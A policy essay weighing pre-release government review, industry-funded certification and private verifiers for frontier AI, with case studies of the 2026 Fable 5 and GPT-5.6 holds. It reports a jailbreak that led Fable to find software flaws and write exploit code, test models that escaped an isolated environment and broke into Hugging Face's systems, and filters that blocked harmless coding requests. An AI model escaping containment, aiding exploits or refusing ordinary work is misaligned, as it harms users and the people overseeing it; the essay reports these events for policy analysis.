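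Finally, review can deter developers from starting projects at all, and nobody observes that loss. A company that expects trouble drops the idea during planning, so there is no delayed launch or rejected application to count. A regulator could approve every model it received and still have discouraged many others, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that review is harmless. But opponents of review can't point to the missing models either, and have to infer the loss from changes in investment or by calculating when a developer would give up.

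### Why a regulator tends towards caution

Opponents expect these burdens to grow because of reviewers' incentives. If officials approve a product that hurts someone, there is a known victim and Congress may hold a hearing, but the people who would have benefited from a product they held back usually don't know what they missed. *An FDA for AI* calls the patients who die waiting for good medicines an "invisible graveyard", for which nobody blames the FDA.

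An official who is blamed more for harm than for lost benefits may block a model that society would gain from releasing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new model would bring benefits worth 100 and has a 2% chance of causing harm worth 1,000. The expected harm is 20, so society gains by releasing it. But if the official gets the full blame for any harm and only a tenth of the blame for lost benefits, the official weighs a harm of 20 against a benefit of 10 and refuses. The official would be just as tempted to ask for another round of tests, which lowers the official's risk while the developer and its customers bear the losses from the delay. Marchand worries in *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* that such an agency, afraid of upsetting licensing boards, would refuse any model able to give professional advice.

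The argument is convincing for an agency that works out of public view, but American AI policy in 2026 has been very public. Officials who answer to a president worried about losing to China can expect blame for delay too. Claims Journal reported that officials hurried to give the industry more clarity after Kimi K3 appeared and AI stocks fell. The wording of a law can also change the incentive. If a model may go on sale unless an official blocks it, as in the draft SAFE AI Act, somebody has to defend the decision to hold it back. Even so, a model still under review has no users to complain, and the public will notice a delay mainly when it already knows what it is missing, as it did when Fable 5 disappeared and hundreds of millions of people lost access.

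### When a developer gives up on a project

Most of these costs fit into a single condition. A developer that cares only about its average profit will start a project if

*chance of approval × share of selling time left × value > development cost + compliance cost*

Value means what the model would earn, after running costs, over the time it is on sale. The condition assumes that earnings arrive evenly over that time and that the developer pays both costs even if the government rejects the model.

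Suppose a model would return 100 and cost 80 to develop. Without review, the developer expects a profit of 20 and goes ahead. If review takes one month of the model's six-month selling life, approves 95% of projects and costs 2, the expected return falls to 0.95 × 5/6 × 100, or about 79, and the cost rises to 82, so the developer drops the project. Review reduces the expected profit by about 23, of which about 17 comes from the lost month, 4 from the risk of refusal and 2 from compliance.

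If buyers value the approval, the project can still go ahead. The approval would have to raise demand by about 4%. If it raises demand by 30%, the return is about 103 and the profit is slightly larger than it would have been without review. The table shows other cases.

| Case | Expected return | Total cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 80 | Go ahead |
| Review takes one month of six | 79 | 82 | Drop |
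| One month of six, demand up 30% | 103 | 82 | Go ahead |
| Two months of six, demand up 30% | 82 | 82 | Roughly break even |
| One month of twelve | 87 | 82 | Go ahead |
| Review runs alongside the developer's own tests and takes no sales time | 95 | 82 | Go ahead |

In this example, review stops only projects with thin margins. With one month lost out of six, a model worth 100 still goes ahead if it costs less than about 77 to develop. The projects most at risk are therefore the expensive or speculative ones, some of which may be the most valuable.

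Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of review is about things that could be measured: how long a review takes, how often it ends in refusal, what it costs, and how many more customers buy an approved model. The 30% figure for additional customers is invented, and surveys of buyers give no reliable figure to replace it. Under current American arrangements the increase is probably close to zero, since customers don't see the outcome of a review. Londoño made a similar point in August in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), when he asked how people would know that a model was safe if the government published neither its tests nor the results. A developer that goes through confidential review may therefore bear all the costs and gain no sales.

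### Economic models in which slower is better

The condition leaves out people the model might harm other than the developer and its customers. Several economists have argued that an unregulated market moves too fast when harm to these people is counted.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to go back. Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. A sector should switch once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on the current probability of disaster, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the damage the technology would then do.

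In one model's numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance falls to about 8%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that switch to the new technology cannot switch back. The best path takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption is slower in the second case because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage, and faster growth makes a short delay matter less to the total value of the future. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be small.

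Firms in the model switch to AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a regulator can improve the outcome by leaving low-risk sectors free to use AI and keeping it out of high-risk ones until the danger has fallen far enough. This supports limits on where people use AI, but gives little support to a short hold on each new AI model. By the same formula, one quiet month lowers the chance of disaster from 20% to about 19.9%. A 30-day review is worthwhile only if tests reveal much more than waiting alone does.

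Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however few people use the technology, although they note that it might learn more from early use. Gans modeled people learning about harm from use and found that faster adoption can then be the better choice, especially if adoption is reversible. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both learning that depends on use and learning that doesn't. They assume that a firm cannot scale a technology back down, and that it gains more from success or suffers less from harm than society does. Under these assumptions, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. For AI this might mean releasing a model to a limited number of users and then to more, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, except that the regulator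 would base each step on what it had learned.

Waiting can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. It uses estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which in one example put the chance of losing control of AI at 75% if development ran at full speed. Gan finds that a lab could lower this to 8% by putting all its computing power into safety for a year and then following the full-speed path, reaching every milestone a year late. Because the lab's computing power keeps growing, the delay lets it use a smaller share for research on stronger models and put the rest into safety. Customers would get nothing in the first two years and would lose 13% of the value of five years of service overall. These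 results depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. On Gan's central assumption, a month of putting all the lab's computing power into safety would cut the danger by about a fifth, but a month of waiting for evaluators would reduce it very little.

The closest match to pre-release review is the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles 2026). In it, a developer has a finished algorithm and is more optimistic than society about its effects on the public. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is, which it would need to know to tax expected harm. The threat of paying for harm later does little to deter an optimistic developer. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy has two stages. If the risk is clearly low, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it requires a trial on a limited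 number of users, then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results.

The 2023 version by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles reached a different conclusion. In it, neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, and the policy that came close to ideal combined testing with liability for harm. A result that changes this much between versions is a weak basis for legislation. The new version also judges every outcome by society's estimate of the risk, which the regulator shares, so a regulator's excessive pessimism never counts as a mistake. Nor does the new version include officials who fear blame.

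Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that industry may capture the regulator and that high compliance costs could stifle innovation. Their model omits the fixed costs of testing, which they say in a footnote would leave some algorithms neither tested nor released. It also assumes the developer has already built its algorithm, so it excludes algorithms that review would discourage companies from building.

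## The case for certification by industry-funded or private bodies

Economists who model regulatory approval usually assume the regulator can run good tests on time. Some people who want outside checks on AI models doubt that a government agency can do this. They would give the work to an industry-funded body or to private firms licensed by the government, and have officials supervise the assessors.

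Supporters of private certification argue partly that government lacks the skill to test models. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that the models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to examine them, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. CAISI's 40 or more evaluations show that government staff can test models, so the stronger argument is that government would struggle to do so at scale. Testing requires a great deal of computing power and staff whom AI companies would also like to hire. A private body can pay closer to industry salaries, and AI companies can easily afford to fund it. But Congress could also use industry money to fund CAISI by charging developers a fee, much as drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews.

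The other part of the case is speed. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes, according to *What They're Saying*, in which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan collects endorsements for a bill. This is a good argument against writing particular tests into a statute, but a weaker one against a government tester, since CAISI can also change its tests without a new law.

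### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

The best-known proposal comes from a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age" (described in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog*, 2026). He wants a new American body, under federal oversight, to test the most powerful models before release. A board of independent technical experts would review the models, and the body would work with government agencies and national laboratories to develop tests for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body could also slow the whole industry down if necessary. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the money.

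Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan inside the government. People familiar with it told reporters in July that it would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. Claims Journal reported that the plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies frustrated by improvised government control. The two industries would have more say in setting safety standards. Nobody outside the administration knew then what the regulator would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do.

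Both plans take as their model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers. Its authority comes from federal securities law, which lets a private association police brokers once it has registered with the SEC. With few exceptions, a firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most of its rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

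FINRA gets most of its money from its members, who pay more than a billion dollars a year in fees based on their revenue, their trades and the number of staff they register. A broker can't switch to a more lenient regulator or refuse to pay after a bad inspection. The main attraction of this arrangement for AI is that developers would fund the assessor without being able to choose it.

Much of FINRA's power would be hard to reproduce through a voluntary agreement. A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to deal with the public, but a developer that left a voluntary AI body could keep selling its models unless a statute prevented it. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending any one of them. If six AI companies shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would supply about 17% of its budget, so a threat by one of them to leave would be serious.

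FINRA is also a poor guide to what an AI certificate would be worth to a buyer. It mostly supervises the firms that sell investments and does not approve each investment before sale, so a customer of a FINRA member can still buy a share that loses all its value. FINRA's record can therefore show whether an industry-funded body can police conduct, but it has little bearing on whether one could judge a new model in a few weeks.

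Hassabis's plan won praise from the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and SpaceX, and it has advanced further than the Treasury's. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The head of the Canadian developer Cohere had just accused the leading American labs of using safety as a cover for a "cartel". His objection has some merit, because companies that pay for a standards body could steer it towards tests that suit their own models or that smaller rivals can't afford. FINRA's rules address a similar danger by giving people from outside the industry a majority over industry members on its board. Hassabis's independent experts could provide the same protection if the companies did not appoint them.

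The three companies do not appear to have opened the new body by early December. The Treasury plan was with the White House chief of staff in July, but the administration has not announced it since. By the end of September, the White House had chosen a lighter arrangement. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

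### The accord of September 2026

Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the lighter arrangement, a two-page accord, on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. A committee of independent directors should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

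The companies agreed on deadlines with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

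The accord creates no legal or regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it. The accord says only that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A company that missed the December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. If it falsely told customers or investors that an auditor had checked its models, it might face legal claims for deception under other laws.

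The commitments also leave out much of what would make an audit useful. Stan points out that they set no date by which auditors must finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. The published commitments do not require the auditor to report to the public or the government, so a bank may learn that its supplier has an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

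The four layers closely resemble the checks on a listed company's accounts, which are internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But accountants apply detailed common standards, and after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. AI auditors do not yet have such standards or an inspector, though the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

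### Independent verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make private checks a legal requirement for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, and the House sent it to committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. She is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version.

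Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations, as the MONITOR Act does. It would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. It would also leave stronger state laws in force, whereas the July version would have displaced state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models.

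The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two levels of private checking. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

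A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which is a harder question than the one the annual auditor answers. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning a material risk of contributing to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The verifier would report at least every six months.

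Several clauses protect the verifier's independence. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, making it harder for the developer to press for changes before officials see it. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence from the industry or failed to warn that models it had verified fell short. The federal government's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

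This is continuous supervision of a company more than approval of a product. Under the July text, a developer could release a model without first getting a favourable report, so a launch would not be delayed unless a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk. The verifier would then have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days provisionally, or 90 days after a written finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order.

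That arrangement addresses some of the developers' complaints about improvised control, since the July bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But it might not have prevented the June order against Anthropic, which relied on export controls, and a future administration could again use a different legal ground.

Private verification would take time to start. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. Even if the department licensed a verifier the day it issued its rules, the hiring deadline could fall about 18 months after the bill became law, no sooner than most of the SAFE AI Act draft would take effect.

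### Private regulators that compete

The FRONTIER Act resembles a proposal that Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield made in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) and developed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They proposed that governments create a market for regulation. The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that showed they could achieve it. Every AI company in the sector would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so the regulators would have a reason to find cheaper and less disruptive methods. The government would monitor the results and could suspend or revoke a licence.

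The appeal of private certification for innovation is that no official has to decide in advance how to test a technology that changes every few months. A private regulator that needed six weeks for a review would lose customers to one that could do the same work in two. Fathom similarly praises the FRONTIER Act because it would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods and hold them to a single public standard.

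But a private regulator can also win customers by being lenient, and then only the government's monitoring keeps standards up. Monitoring works well for car accidents, which happen often enough to count, but badly for catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each client of a careful regulator has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, and each client of a careless one has a 2% chance. If each regulator has five clients, then after five years the careful one has about a 78% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 60%. Since even the careless regulator will probably have a clean record, officials would have to look at smaller failures or retest some of the models themselves.

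Another difficulty is that verifiers would have few customers. Perhaps half a dozen companies would need a licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act's top threshold. A verifier with two clients might lose half its income if one left.

### What happens when a company pays its own assessor

An experiment in India measured how much this conflict of interest matters. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential to pollute to get a yearly audit from a private firm. Under the usual system, the factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 factories to it.

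In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories instead of letting factories choose them. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings at some factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance, and the new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the problem was mainly their incentives rather than their ability to measure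 pollution.

Factories under the new system also cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28%, compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which the regulator was most likely to punish, so honest reports seem to have worked because a regulator with the power to punish read them.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Still, those changes are a useful list of features to look for in the AI proposals.

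| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, new system | Chance | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Engineers who repeat some readings |
| Hassabis's standards body | Nobody, as there is one body | Mostly the industry | The federal government |
| Treasury plan | Nobody, as there is one regulator | Undecided in July | The SEC, in a role still undecided |
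| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | The Commerce Department, through licences |
| September accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | The company's own board committee |

The accord is closest to Gujarat's old system. Its auditors may be honest and competent, and a famous audit firm has a reputation to protect, but each will know that its client can hire somebody else next year. The FRONTIER Act's ban on paying annual auditors according to their findings helps only a little, because it does not cover the decision to rehire them. Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, since the companies that issue bonds pay them for the ratings.

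The body Hassabis proposes comes closer to the new system. Developers could not shop around because there would be only one assessor, and no single company would control the assessor's income because the budget would be shared. The industry as a whole could still underfund the body if it became too strict. A levy set by law would guard against that better than voluntary contributions.

Random assignment would conflict with Hadfield and Clark's market, in which regulators compete for customers who can choose between them. The government could keep some competition by assigning more work to verifiers whose findings others could confirm by repeating the tests. Verifiers would then compete on accuracy, though they would have less reason to be quick or cheap.

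None of the AI proposals clearly includes the repeated measurements. Repeating a test should in some ways be easier for AI than for smoke, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the verifier examined. But experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model is safe, whereas engineers agree on how to measure particles in a chimney. CAISI could begin with tests that have clear answers, such as whether a model can break into a particular system, and repeat a random sample of them after release, when they would no longer delay the launch.

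## How long review has delayed AI releases

Much of the burden on a developer comes from delay, whoever does the testing. Two American cases from the summer of 2026 have dates clear enough to measure the delay. A government order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days, and OpenAI withheld GPT-5.6 from most customers for 13 days at the government's request. Neither was a routine review, so these figures are a poor guide to how long one would take.

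### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On Friday evening, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both under export controls. Anthropic now needed a licence to supply them to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, and faced penalties if it did not comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so every customer lost access. Its older models stayed available, so customers lost only the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

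The government feared a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon and the model as Fable. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable into finding several software flaws and writing code that showed how to exploit one of them.

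Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, attackers could get elsewhere almost everything the withdrawal kept from them. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. It also reported that CAISI had tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic is the only source for CAISI's view.

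To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding. Fable's filters were already blocking many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic had set a wider safety margin than for any earlier model. Programmers were without Fable for two and a half weeks, and it was slightly worse for their work when it returned.

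On 26 June, after 14 days, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

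It is unclear how much of this time was spent on testing. The official who spoke to Axios in June said that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might happen within weeks. If so, the release was waiting on the government's defences, and testing Fable faster would not have shortened the delay. Lutnick later said that officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to bring the model into "alignment" with American interests, which is the sort of work a better-staffed testing body could finish sooner.

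The government's tests before the launch had not prevented any of this. Government testers, private testers and Anthropic staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Amazon's jailbreak was narrow, and Anthropic thinks that every model on the market has narrow ones. If so, a reviewer who treats any jailbreak as a reason for withdrawal could withdraw any model on the market.

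Anthropic has since proposed a way to score how serious a jailbreak is, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would take and how easily someone could find the technique. If the government and the industry had agreed on such a scale before June, they might still have disagreed about Fable's score, but they would have been using the same criteria.

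### The restriction of GPT-5.6

The government stepped in before the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, then asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

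OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI sent customers' names to the government and received feedback on them (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI rated the model's danger below the top level in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version, Sol, had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but had not built a complete working attack by itself.

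The limit also covered two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price. Many customers had no use for the hacking skills that worried the government, and for them the restriction mainly delayed a price cut. A hypothetical company that spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 would have missed $65,000 in savings over the 13 days.

CAISI tested the model during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions and made changes at the government's request. Axios reported on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch, which followed on 9 July. By then OpenAI had started to widen the preview abroad, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*.

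The White House denied that it had cleared anything and described the tests and meetings as voluntary. That fits the text of the executive order, but in practice OpenAI held GPT-5.6 back because officials asked and released it once they had finished. The denial matters more to buyers, because a bank can hardly cite a government approval that the government says it never gave.

The true delay may have been shorter or longer than 13 days. OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the safeguards for two more weeks before the full launch. If it would have done this testing first anyway, the request delayed the launch very little. But the company's objections to the process suggest that it would otherwise have released the model more widely on 26 June. The launch may also have already been delayed during the month of government previews, in which case 13 days is too low.

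### Export control, requests and testing

These two cases combine three kinds of government action that affect timing differently. An export control is a binding order with penalties, and it lasts until officials lift it. A requested restriction has no such penalties but also has no fixed end. Voluntary testing can take place while the developer is still preparing the launch, so it need not delay the release.

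Only the testing resembles the routine review that the executive order provides for. There is little sign that it delayed launches before June. If Axios is right about GPT-5.6, none of CAISI's earlier evaluations had led the government to ask for a restricted launch. Developers may have quietly moved launch dates to make time for the tests, but outsiders would not know.

The summer's interventions show that officials can hold a release after testing if they dislike a result or have not agreed on what counts as passing. A developer could plan for a fixed 30 days, but without published criteria it can't predict how long a hold will last. Under a law such as the MONITOR Act, the time officials take to decide would count as part of the review.

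New models replace each other quickly, so even a short delay can matter. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after Fable 5, so the 18 days of export controls took up about 21% of Fable 5's time as the company's newest general model. OpenAI's next flagship arrived on 3 September, 69 days after the GPT-5.6 preview began, and the 13-day restriction took up 19% of that time. These shares are well above the 7–10% that a month takes from a typical model's life. They probably overstate the lost revenue, because customers keep using a model after a better one appears. Even so, losses of this size could make a project with thin margins unprofitable under the condition set out earlier.

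### Releases after the August framework

There is little public information about how the government tested the models released after the White House introduced its testing framework, so it is hard to tell whether the framework has slowed the industry.

OpenAI itself imposed the clearest delay, on GPT-6 Astra. In July the company disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also concluded that Astra might reach the "critical" level in its safety policy, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for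 several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, with most paying customers to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's launch-day summary, *Safety overview* (2026), mention neither a government tester nor a government hold. The government may nonetheless have tested Astra, since OpenAI's agreement with CAISI still covered such tests and companies don't always announce them.

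OpenAI's own caution therefore seems to have delayed Astra longer than the government's request delayed GPT-5.6. This weakens the claim that review takes away weeks a developer would otherwise spend selling the model. If the developer would have waited anyway, a government can test the model during those weeks without delaying the launch. But OpenAI could choose which work to pause and could resume it as soon as the company was satisfied, while a regulator may be slower to react.

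The tests themselves can be quick. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts told the model to attack a widely used browser and gave it no further ideas. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to beat the official version. Astra also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Setting up such tests and checking the results takes longer, but 30 days looks like enough to discover that a model is dangerous. Repairing its safeguards may take much longer, in which case the repair delays the launch more than the testing does.

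Less is public about the other releases:

- **Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.** Anthropic promised on 30 June to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to assign staff to help with the tests. Fable 5.1 became generally available on 1 September, while its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November. There is no public figure for how long officials had either model, and no sign of a hold.
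- **Gemini 3.5 Pro and Gemini 4.** Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its June launch, and in late July Google was still testing it with partners, as 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported. The timing might suggest that the government was involved, since June was also the month of the other two interventions, but there is no evidence for this, and an ordinary technical problem would look the same from outside. Gemini 4 was out by October. The length of any government test of it is not public.
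- **GPT-6.2 Astra.** The model was on the market by November, again without any public sign of a government hold or a figure for the length of a test.

The pace of releases gives some indirect evidence. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week as Astra, a month after the framework was ready, so the government was evidently not holding up the whole industry. Fable 5.2 came about 10 weeks after Fable 5.1, which came 12 weeks after Fable 5. These gaps don't rule out a constant delay, however, because they would be the same if every model waited 30 days.

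### China's filing system

China has required a form of approval for longer than any other large AI market. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt, so a Chinese bank could give its analysts a model that has not been through this process.

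A developer first tests its own model. Under a 2024 technical standard, it must draw up at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them political, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Without this last limit, a model could pass by refusing everything. The developer must also check samples of its training data. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, which runs its own checks and passes the application on to the national office. Services built on a model that has already passed can use a simpler local registration.

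The regulator publishes a list of the services that pass but not how long each one waited. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. One company's experience is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a process that has two levels of review and allows repeated attempts.

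The number of registered services rose from 302 at the end of 2024 to more than 700 at the end of 2025, or more than one a day. This rate doesn't show how long each review took. At one approval a day, the annual total would be the same whether each review took a week or four months. With four-month reviews, about 120 applications would be under review at any time.

Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot shows how uncertainty about the rules can delay a release longer than the review does. Baidu presented it on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public 168 days later, on 31 August, when the first group of services got permission. The Interim Measures were in force for only the last 16 of those days. For most of the time, Baidu offered limited access while the government was still writing the rules.

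Chinese developers have remained competitive under this system, as Kimi K3 showed in July 2026, so requiring approval for public services evidently does not stop a country from producing strong models, though developers might have moved faster without it. China's register also gives buyers a public list of services, which Americans lack. But a listing mostly means that a service meets the state's content rules, so it is of little help to a lender who needs to know whether a model can assess a loan application.

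### Delayed launches in the European Union

The European Union does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can act against a dangerous model.

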